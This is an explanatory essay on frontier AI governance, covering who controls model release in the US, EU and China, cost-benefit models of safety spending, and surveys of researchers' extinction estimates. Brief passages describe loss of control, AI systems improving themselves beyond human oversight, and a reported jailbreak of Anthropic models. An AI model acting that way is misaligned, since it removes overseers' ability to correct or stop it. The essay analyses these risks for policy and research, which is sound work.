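# Is the response to AI risk too strong or too weak, and who should control frontier AI?

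## What is in dispute and who decides now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead that work. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The models write software, help with research and find security holes in other people's programs. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that it thought too good at hacking for general release, and the dangers of such systems have been an ordinary political issue since then.

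People disagree about whether the public and governments are doing too much or too little about AI for the size of the danger. They also disagree about whether companies, outside inspectors, states or some international body should make the decisions. Agreeing on the first question would not settle the second, because two people who both put the chance of disaster at one in ten can still disagree about whether a company or a ministry is more likely to prevent it.

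### The terms, and the harms people have in mind

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by removing the safeguards that its developer (the company or state body that trained it) put in. Some developers keep their best weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others let anyone download theirs, which makes the model "open-weight". Nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them.

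Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A badly aligned system that people can still switch off is a faulty product. The worse case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system.

Much of the fear about loss of control concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned late in 2026 that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves past human ability, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The definition is unclear. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it includes a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Nobody could enforce a ban on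 recursive self-improvement without first deciding whether such cases count.

"Frontier" is also a moving benchmark, as the Center for American Progress points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), so a rule for frontier models will cover different systems each year. According to the same think tank, the 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts the harms into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse means deliberately doing damage with AI, for example in a cyberattack or with a biological weapon. Loss of control counts as a malfunction. Mass job loss is a systemic risk, which comes from wide use across the economy and could happen even if every system works as intended. Many people would add concentration of power, fearing that whoever controls the systems will gain too much power over everybody else. These harms need very different remedies,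 since better security for model weights will stop theft but won't help workers who lose their jobs.

### Worry, salience, spending and law

Someone who complains that society is overreacting to AI could mean its worry, salience, spending or law. Worry is the concern people express in polls. Salience is how much the issue weighs in their votes and priorities, and it can stay low for years while worry runs high. Spending is the money and staff that go into reducing the risk. Law is the rules that somebody can enforce against a developer who would rather not comply.

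Public concern, government spending and law can move separately. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters told NBC's exit poll in the November 2026 midterm elections that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. That is evidence that voters care about these issues, but the finding combines the two, and a voter angry about a data centre near her home may have no view on rogue models. Spending can lag behind official orders. In June President Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI-related software flaws, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that his order relied on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the job. *United States*, a survey of the rules by the lawyer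 Jonathan Tam, finds binding duties in several states, but at the federal level it finds voluntary safeguards and bills that Congress has not passed.

Worry and salience mostly measure the public's response to AI risk, while laws and much of the spending are part of governments' response. A claim that "we" are overreacting may therefore be true of the public but false of governments, or the reverse.

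A strong response can also be aimed at the wrong target. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both off for everyone, and the public did not regain access to Fable 5 until 30 June (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Amazon researchers had reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way round the models' safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak. If that is right, the government shut down one company's product over an ability that several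 companies were selling. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, however, and when Rasser wrote in July it was still unclear whether any third party had validated the jailbreak claims.

### Who takes each decision

Somebody has to decide whether to start training a model, and then whether to use it inside the company (internal deployment), often for further AI research. The next decisions are whether to release it to customers and, for some models, whether to publish the weights. Somebody may later decide to withdraw the model.

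| Decision | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start training | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Use internally | Developer; California requires large developers to assess the risk | Developer; lawyers dispute whether the AI Act's duties apply | Developer |
| Release | Developer on paper; since June 2026 the White House has also had a say in practice | Developer, with duties under the AI Act | Developer, after a state security assessment and filing |
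| Publish weights | Developer | Developer, with duties under the AI Act | Developer |
| Withdraw | Developer; the Commerce Department has forced it once | Developer; the European Commission can request it | Developer; regulators can suspend a public service |

Developers face the fewest legal limits while they are still developing a model. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, states that its model-testing section does not authorise a mandatory licence to develop or release a model. In the EU, the duties apply to models that a company places on the market, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 97* excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before then. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public and exempt development and in-house use.

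Whether EU law covers a company's internal use of its own models is disputed. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company which builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service has normally placed the model on the market. The exception applies only if the use is purely internal and not essential to any product or service for others, people's rights are unaffected, and the model does not have "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. A frontier model would usually fail the last condition. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues on similar grounds that the Act covers most internal deployment at frontier companies. The opposing reading relies on the article on the Act's scope, which covers "placing on the market" general-purpose models but omits "putting into service". Even if Apollo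 is right, the developer still decides whether to use a model internally, and the Act only adds duties to that decision.

American practice has moved furthest from the written rules on model releases. Trump's order invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them, and called the scheme voluntary. The Anthropic shutdown came ten days later. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, which leans Democratic, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both call this de facto licensing. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026),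 in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered. Chinese regulators have a more formal role. A company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the state before offering the public a chatbot able to sway opinion. It is much harder for outsiders to see how far officials also steer the big developers informally.

Publishing a model's weights is the one step nobody can reverse, and American law does little to restrain it. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. In Europe, Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, lists direct download as one way of placing a model on the market. Chinese companies publish freely. Alibaba and DeepSeek released open models within a few weeks in April 2026,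 according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026).

The power to force a withdrawal has its clearest written basis in Europe, where *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The American legal basis is shaky. Rasser points to an unsettled question in export law, which is whether a foreigner's use of a model on an American server counts as an export when the software never leaves the country. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer sued over the order. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a proper statute. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's draft bill would let the Commerce Department do so only by asking a federal judge.

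### The main camps

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, represents the view that the developers' own experts should solve alignment. On 29 September 2026 he and the leaders of five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that he called it a significant positive step. The signatories promised internal controls, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the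 year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the arrangement partly because each company picks its own auditor, but a critic would object to that feature.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, is among those who want outsiders to check the developers, as the title of Wheeler (2026), *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, shows. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to self-regulation on the grounds that there is no safety regime if safety depends on which chief executive is in charge. She is equally critical of a federal review that the companies help to design.

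Others think the state, or a group of states, should own or run frontier AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that no start-up can handle superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field), and that some form of US government project would have to take over. He left the project's legal form open. People like Adam Thierer oppose this. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that every big communications technology has provoked demands for central control.

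Senator Bernie Sanders wants development to stop. The bill that he and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist. It would also create a cabinet-level agency, so his position overlaps with that of people who want outside oversight.

President Trump thinks the danger is exaggerated. He has called the campaign against AI and data centres a "sick conspiracy" that serves China, and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* reports.

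### How the size of the risk bears on control

People's views on who should control frontier AI depend partly on how large they think the risk is. The larger the possible harm, the more of it would fall on people who neither own shares in the company nor sit on its board, and the weaker the case for leaving the choice to those who profit. People who think the danger is small will mostly notice the drawbacks of inspections and delays.

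But many people's views do not fit this pattern. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, takes Mythos's hacking ability seriously and thinks a hands-off policy is unlikely to work. Yet in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he rejects nationalisation, partly because foreigners make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies and a government project might be unable to employ them. He also rejects licensing, because he thinks no single body could understand so wide a range of risks or should hold so much power. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and is wary of new regulation, but still wants independent evaluators inside the companies with access to unreleased models. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, sees no risk of superintelligence but fears the people who own the technology.

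They hold different beliefs about institutions, including who understands the models well enough to judge them and whether an authority with the power to block a model would use it fairly. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which is a reason to rely on the companies' experts but also to worry that nobody else can check their work. People who think the risk is high have more reason to want a strong authority, but also more reason to fear its misuse, because control over such a dangerous technology would be valuable to whoever runs that authority. As a hypothetical example, the Center for American Progress says that under the present unpublished rules an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to the newest models before an election, refuse it to the Democrats, and tell no one.

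## How to judge whether a response is too strong or too weak

Economists judge a safety measure by comparing the harm its last step prevents with what people give up for that step. On this test, the response to AI risk is too weak if another billion dollars of research or another month of testing would prevent enough harm to justify the money or the delay. It is too strong if the last billion or the last month did not. The test depends on how much people can reduce a danger as well as how large it is. Spending on a huge danger that nobody can reduce is a waste, while a small danger may be well worth removing if doing so takes little money or time.

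One can at least try to add up the costs of spending and laws, but worry does little harm until it changes what people do. Cost-benefit analysis is therefore more useful for judging governments and companies than for judging anxious voters.

### The price of a small risk of death

Governments already put a price on small risks of death. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that officials either ask people what they would pay to be slightly safer or observe what they do, such as how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, though it doesn't mean anyone would accept $10 million to die. The US Department of Transportation's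 main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

The economist Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). The sum is so large because it covers the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, while GDP is an annual figure. Jones was at Stanford when he wrote the paper and has since moved to the AI industry. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that he is one of three economists who left academic jobs for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind.

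### Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical person who divides her income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of human extinction. Every dollar she spends on safety is a dollar less to enjoy now, but it gives her a better chance of living out her life. She should keep spending until the last dollar does her as much good in safety as it would in consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into a formula:

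s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, so the left side is safety spending divided by consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is how much her remaining years are worth, divided by one year's consumption. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption.

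For a lower bound, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 per cent and effectiveness is 0.01. A 1 per cent rise in spending would then cut the risk by 0.01 per cent, from 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. Multiplying the three terms gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and s is slightly lower. Jones's January 2025 draft called it "likely optimal" to spend at least this share of GDP. By March he had softened that to "could be optimal".

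A fuller answer depends on how fast the risk falls as spending rises. In his baseline, Jones assumes that the danger arrives in ten years and that half of the 1 per cent risk would remain however much was spent. Each year's worth of GDP spent would halve what was left of the other half. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, a figure that appears in both the January and March drafts. If the risk is half as large, the best level is 8.3 per cent.

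| Jones's assumptions | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) | Risk that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 1% risk, half of it removable | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2 | 0.62 |
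| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56 |

The best amount to spend on safety can also be zero, if even the first dollar does less good there than in consumption. In Jones's model, this happens when the risk is as low as 0.1 per cent. It also happens after a fivefold cut in either how much of the risk anyone can remove or how effective the spending is. Jones ran 10 million simulations with risks from 0 to 2 per cent and a wide range of values for the other parameters. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

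### An error in the sums

These percentages are too high on Jones's own numbers. He values removing all the removable risk at 60 per cent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about 1.6 years' GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. In dollars, each American would pay about $134,000 to cut a 1 per cent risk to 0.67 per cent, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

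The cause seems to be a mix-up of units. The model counts the safety bought by ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. If it counts the cost of all ten years, the best spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP for a 10 per cent risk and 8.3 per cent for a 5 per cent risk. At Jones's baseline risk of 1 per cent, the best spending is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The lower bound also falls, to about $1,000 a person over a decade, or $34 billion a year for the whole United States.

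Two economists commented on the paper, Chevalier (2025) in *Existential AI risk* and Lashkari in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, but neither raises this point in writing. Jones seems to have kept his results. In the abstract of the published chapter, he still writes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. In January 2026 he was still giving an average of about 8 per cent, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford.

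A rule from information security gives a rough upper limit on how much to spend on reducing a risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb, who showed that under broad assumptions the best spending on protection never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1 per cent chance of losing it is an expected loss of $100,000. The limit would then be $37,000 a person, or roughly 4 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, and the right amount could be far below it.

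Jones's simplest calculation avoids the error. Spread over two decades, $100,000 a person is between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP a year. But that is the most anyone should pay to remove the whole risk, and no known measure would do that. His argument still supports very large spending if the risk is several per cent and money can reduce it. He cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If the risk is 1 per cent or less, the case for such spending depends on finding measures that work much better than his baseline assumes.

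### Covid and asteroids as yardsticks

Jones also draws a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. If that was reasonable and the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice to reduce that risk would be reasonable too.

He concedes that the pandemic was short and that few people think the 4 per cent was the right amount. The 0.3 per cent also counts people who died despite the precautions, whereas a cost-benefit test needs the number of deaths the precautions prevented, which could be higher or lower. Lashkari adds that Covid's deaths and costs were much clearer than those of an AI catastrophe. People who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, as Chevalier notes. But a country that pays to make AI safer protects everyone, including countries that pay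 nothing, so each government has a reason to let others pay.

Chevalier thinks asteroid defence is a closer parallel, since a large enough asteroid could kill everyone. She roughly estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion to reduce the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones. Her estimate assumes, as a guess, that the programme halved the risk. But if she is even roughly right, Americans have never paid for protection against extinction at the rate Jones's method requires, although asteroid defence is popular.

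That could mean people mind extinction less than Jones assumes by counting it as the sum of everyone's separate deaths, or that they find tiny probabilities hard to grasp. If the second explanation is right, the asteroid budget is also too small, and it would be odd to use it to justify a weak response to AI risk.

### The case without future generations

Some philosophers hold that extinction would be bad mainly because it would prevent the lives of countless future people. Shulman and Thornley think this longtermist argument is a poor guide for a democracy, because many voters reject its premise and because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule cuts in the risk of extinction. They argue instead that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all.

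Their example is a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population under 9 billion, each American's chance of dying would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

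Since the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, Shulman and Thornley discount it at 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits to them alone exceed the programme's cost. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the programme would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

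Most of this money would go on pandemics, however. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion over the decade. The argument is also much firmer for pandemics, because Shulman and Thornley can use history instead of forecasts. A pandemic as bad as Covid comes about once a century, and one estimate puts Covid's cost to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures cost. Nobody has a comparable record for AI disasters. For the programme as a whole, they offer only their judgment that it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe in the coming decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, the programme stops paying for itself if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points, and no data can show whether it is above or below that.

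They are right, though, that the disagreement over future people matters less than it seems. Someone who cares only about people alive today can still think governments spend too little, if she accepts the estimates of risk and effectiveness.

### What society spends now

Nobody publishes a full account of spending on AI safety. The best figures cover philanthropy. Adding up the funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gives roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total would come from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Many of the numbers are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The estimate for Longview Philanthropy is double its figure for the first half of the year.

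The companies' own spending could be much larger, but they reveal little about it. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column by Parmy Olson from March 2026, cites a count by the research firm Glass.ai, which found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The first three said the count was too low but declined to give their own, and Anthropic objected that its safety work is spread across all its main teams. Such figures depend heavily on what counts as safety work, because making a chatbot reliable both makes it safer and helps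 to sell it.

Government spending is even harder to add up. Shulman and Thornley mention a $20 million American grant programme from 2023. Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that Congress and the president were cutting spending on AI risk while keeping the asteroid budget.

Jones's minimum of 1 per cent of GDP would be more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times the philanthropic total for 2026. Even if companies and governments spend ten times as much as philanthropists, total spending is less than a tenth of that minimum. Philanthropy alone also falls far short of the corrected lower bound of $34 billion a year, but generous assumptions about company spending bring the total within a factor of two of it. Current spending therefore looks too low if the risk is several per cent and money can reduce it. If the risk is 1 per cent or below, the comparison shows only that cheap and effective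 measures, if there are any, should get more money.

### The cost of delay

In his spending model, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and that the economy will grow, so safety spending never delays either, but much of the actual debate is about delay. In an earlier paper, "The AI Dilemma" (2024), he asked what risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year.

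The acceptable risk of extinction depends on how much people value extra income once they are already comfortable. According to Jones's slides of August 2025, a person should accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction if doubling her income does her as much good when she is rich as when she is poor, which economists call logarithmic utility. If the benefit of extra income fades faster than that, the acceptable risk falls to 2 per cent or less, because people who already live well would rather live longer than consume more.

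The acceptable risk goes up again if AI also saves lives. If AI cured enough cancer and heart disease to halve death rates, even the more cautious person would accept a 25 per cent risk of disaster, because dying of cancer is as bad for her as being killed by AI. On this view, a pause would also lead to deaths, among people with diseases that a later AI would have cured. So two people can agree on the chance of disaster and still disagree about whether a two-year pause would be an overreaction. But if AI raises growth only slightly and the cures don't arrive, there is much less to lose by waiting.

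Slowing down may also affect the danger. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, separates the risk of building each more powerful model from the risk of having such a model in use month after month. Slower development leaves the first risk unchanged and increases the second, but it gives safety research more time. Gan cites 2026 work by Nick Bostrom that weighs the safety gained by waiting against the dangers of waiting. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) goes further, pointing out that faster technological progress can lower the total risk if it brings effective safety measures sooner. That argument requires safety to advance at least roughly as fast as capability, which advocates of slowing down doubt.

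### Harm that nobody can undo

Adopting a technology too slowly means losing some benefits for a while, but adopting it too fast may do permanent damage. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model this difference in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, society learns about a technology's dangers over time and does best by adopting it gradually. If the harm is irreversible, it can be right to delay even a technology that looks good on average, because waiting preserves the option to stop. Jones's spending model leaves this out because its typical person makes one decision and never learns anything new.

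The argument works only if waiting teaches people something. Gan mentions a model by Joshua Gans in which society learns about the technology by using it, and in that model faster adoption is generally better. Each may be true of different parts of AI. Companies have found many faults in chatbots only because millions of people used them. But nobody can learn about an irrecoverable loss of control by trying it out. Irreversibility therefore supports caution at particular points, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, more than it supports slow adoption in general. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as when a patient dies before a cure arrives.

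### Probabilities without a record

Actuaries can price car insurance from records of past crashes, but no such record exists for AI catastrophe, so every figure in these models is somebody's judgment. Lashkari lists several ways even expert judgments go wrong, including overconfidence and sensitivity to how a question is framed. He also quotes critics who say that people worried about extinction funded and worded the best-known survey.

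Even with millions of simulations, the result depends on the range of risk the modeller assumes. When Jones changed only the top of that range, from 2 to 10 per cent, average spending in his simulations rose from 8.1 to 20.7 per cent of GDP. Lashkari raises another approach, which is to pick the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability. This favours strong precautions, but people still have to argue over which probabilities are plausible. It can also favour weaker precautions if someone describes an equally bad outcome from falling behind a rival.

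It is more useful to ask how much a measure would have to achieve to be worth its cost. Jones's slides call spending $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify". Over ten years, that is about $2,900 for each American. At $10 million a life, the spending breaks even if it cuts each person's chance of dying by about 3 in 10,000. That is a three-hundredth of the risk for someone who puts it at 10 per cent, and nearly a third for someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent. They still disagree, but each can now ask whether the money would reduce the risk by that much, and evidence might help answer that.

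### What the money would buy

There is currently very little of that evidence. Jones's lower bound rests on an effectiveness figure that he says "seems plausible", and in his simulations, spending a year's GDP removes anywhere from 0 to 99 per cent of the removable risk. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the summary of the case left out how much risk reduction each dollar buys. The reader also observed that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse.

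This is a serious objection, because safety research can also make AI more capable. A technique that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it easier to sell, and the profits pay for a stronger model. Gan notes that it is hard to tell safety research from capabilities research. A hundredfold increase in funding also wouldn't produce a hundred times as much good work if too few people are able to do it.

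Knowing this little is a reason to start with modest spending on measures that people can test, and to spend more where the results are good, rather than to spend nothing. It also makes any particular percentage of GDP hard to defend.

These models also leave out some of the harms people fear, because the value of a statistical life covers only deaths. Lashkari points out that mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power could be catastrophic without killing anyone, and a model that counts only deaths would put the value of preventing such a catastrophe at zero.

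### From a budget to a policy

Even if Jones is right that society spends far too little on safety, it does not necessarily follow that development should stop. In his paper, he asks how much to invest in safety, assuming that AI goes ahead. In his slides, he leaves open whether to slow down, focus on narrower kinds of AI or tax AI chips. A research grant costs roughly what the government pays for it, but a ban would also deprive people of AI's benefits while it lasts, and it may achieve little if development moves to another country.

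In Gan's model, a developer can reduce the risk of catastrophe without delaying any advance in capability. In the main scenario, a developer going at full speed gives 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research and faces a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, lowers that chance to 51 per cent, and customers lose 11.5 per cent of the service they would have had in that period. Gan built the scenario from assumptions and does not present it as a forecast. In some versions of the model, it is better to slow capability research as well, for instance when customers have already given up a lot of service. Lashkari doubts that reducing the risk can be separated so fully from slowing development in practice, since most proposals for doing the first would also affect the pace of development.

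A developer that takes a risk with everyone's lives keeps the profits but bears only a small part of the possible loss, so it will tend to spend too little on safety. This is a good economic argument for some kind of public action, but it supports a tax, a research programme, a liability rule or an inspectorate equally well. The choice among them depends on what each would prevent, what it would cost and how badly the people in charge might misuse it. If Anthropic is right about how little the jailbreak exposed, the June order that took Fable 5 offline made people almost no safer, however large the total risk from AI may be.

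## How large the risk is thought to be

Estimates of the risk from AI come from asking people, and the answers vary widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey of AI researchers in which a quarter put the chance of human extinction or something comparable at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. Under Jones's cost-benefit formula, the first group's estimates would justify spending little or nothing on safety, while the second group's would justify spending a great deal.

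### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran that survey and three earlier ones. It invites everyone it can reach who has published in leading AI venues. For the 2024 round, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and about one person in ten replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. It published the results only in September 2026, so the answers predate all of that year's alarms.

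The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent. The mean was 18.3 per cent, because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

Whether to use the mean or the median depends on how much one trusts that minority's answers. The mean is better for someone who thinks all respondents are equally likely to be right, because even a small chance that the pessimists are right adds a lot to the overall risk. Someone who suspects that the extreme answers are careless has reason to prefer the median.

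The results have varied between surveys. In the first AI Impacts survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers divided 100 per cent among possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent. The figure for a similar question in a separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), was 2 per cent. On the main question in its present wording, the median was 5 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024.

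That doubling overstates the change in researchers' views. People tend to answer in round numbers, and in 2023 between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question, already gave at least 10 per cent. In 2024 the share was 51 per cent across all versions of the question. When the share is close to half, a few people moving from 5 to 10 per cent can double the median.

### What the wording does

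*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that AI Impacts gave each respondent in the 2023 round one of three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment, chosen at random. The median answer was 5 per cent for the general version and 10 per cent for a version that asked only about cases resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. These medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted herself, but the gap shows how tentative researchers' estimates are.

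Their forecasts of when AI will arrive depend even more on how the question is worded. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, researchers gave the same odds for 2098.

Estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In late 2025, MIT researchers questioned a panel of 272 experts in three rounds. The panel judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, but also losses of more than $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. The panel's figures therefore do not indicate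 the chance of extinction, although newspapers often print the two kinds of estimate side by side.

### Who answers

Critics of AI Impacts suspect that researchers who are worried about AI are more likely to answer its surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95 per cent of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it. She also found that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else.

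This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result. But it also means that people who had barely considered the subject gave the same answer as those who had. The five per cent figure may partly reflect respondents who thought the outcome was unlikely but didn't want to rule it out. Grace herself advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates, and thinks they are mainly useful for disproving the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

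Other biases could push the figure either way. Portfolio reports that the sample probably contains too few staff from frontier companies, because they publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These researchers might expect powerful AI sooner, which could make them more or less worried.

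The effect can be very large when respondents are more self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50 per cent to almost the same question among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result of asking 241 language models. That figure presumably reflects what people have written, so it should not count as another opinion.

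### What researchers worry about most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 11 per cent of the respondents who named a country worked in the UK, although people sometimes describe this as a survey of British researchers.

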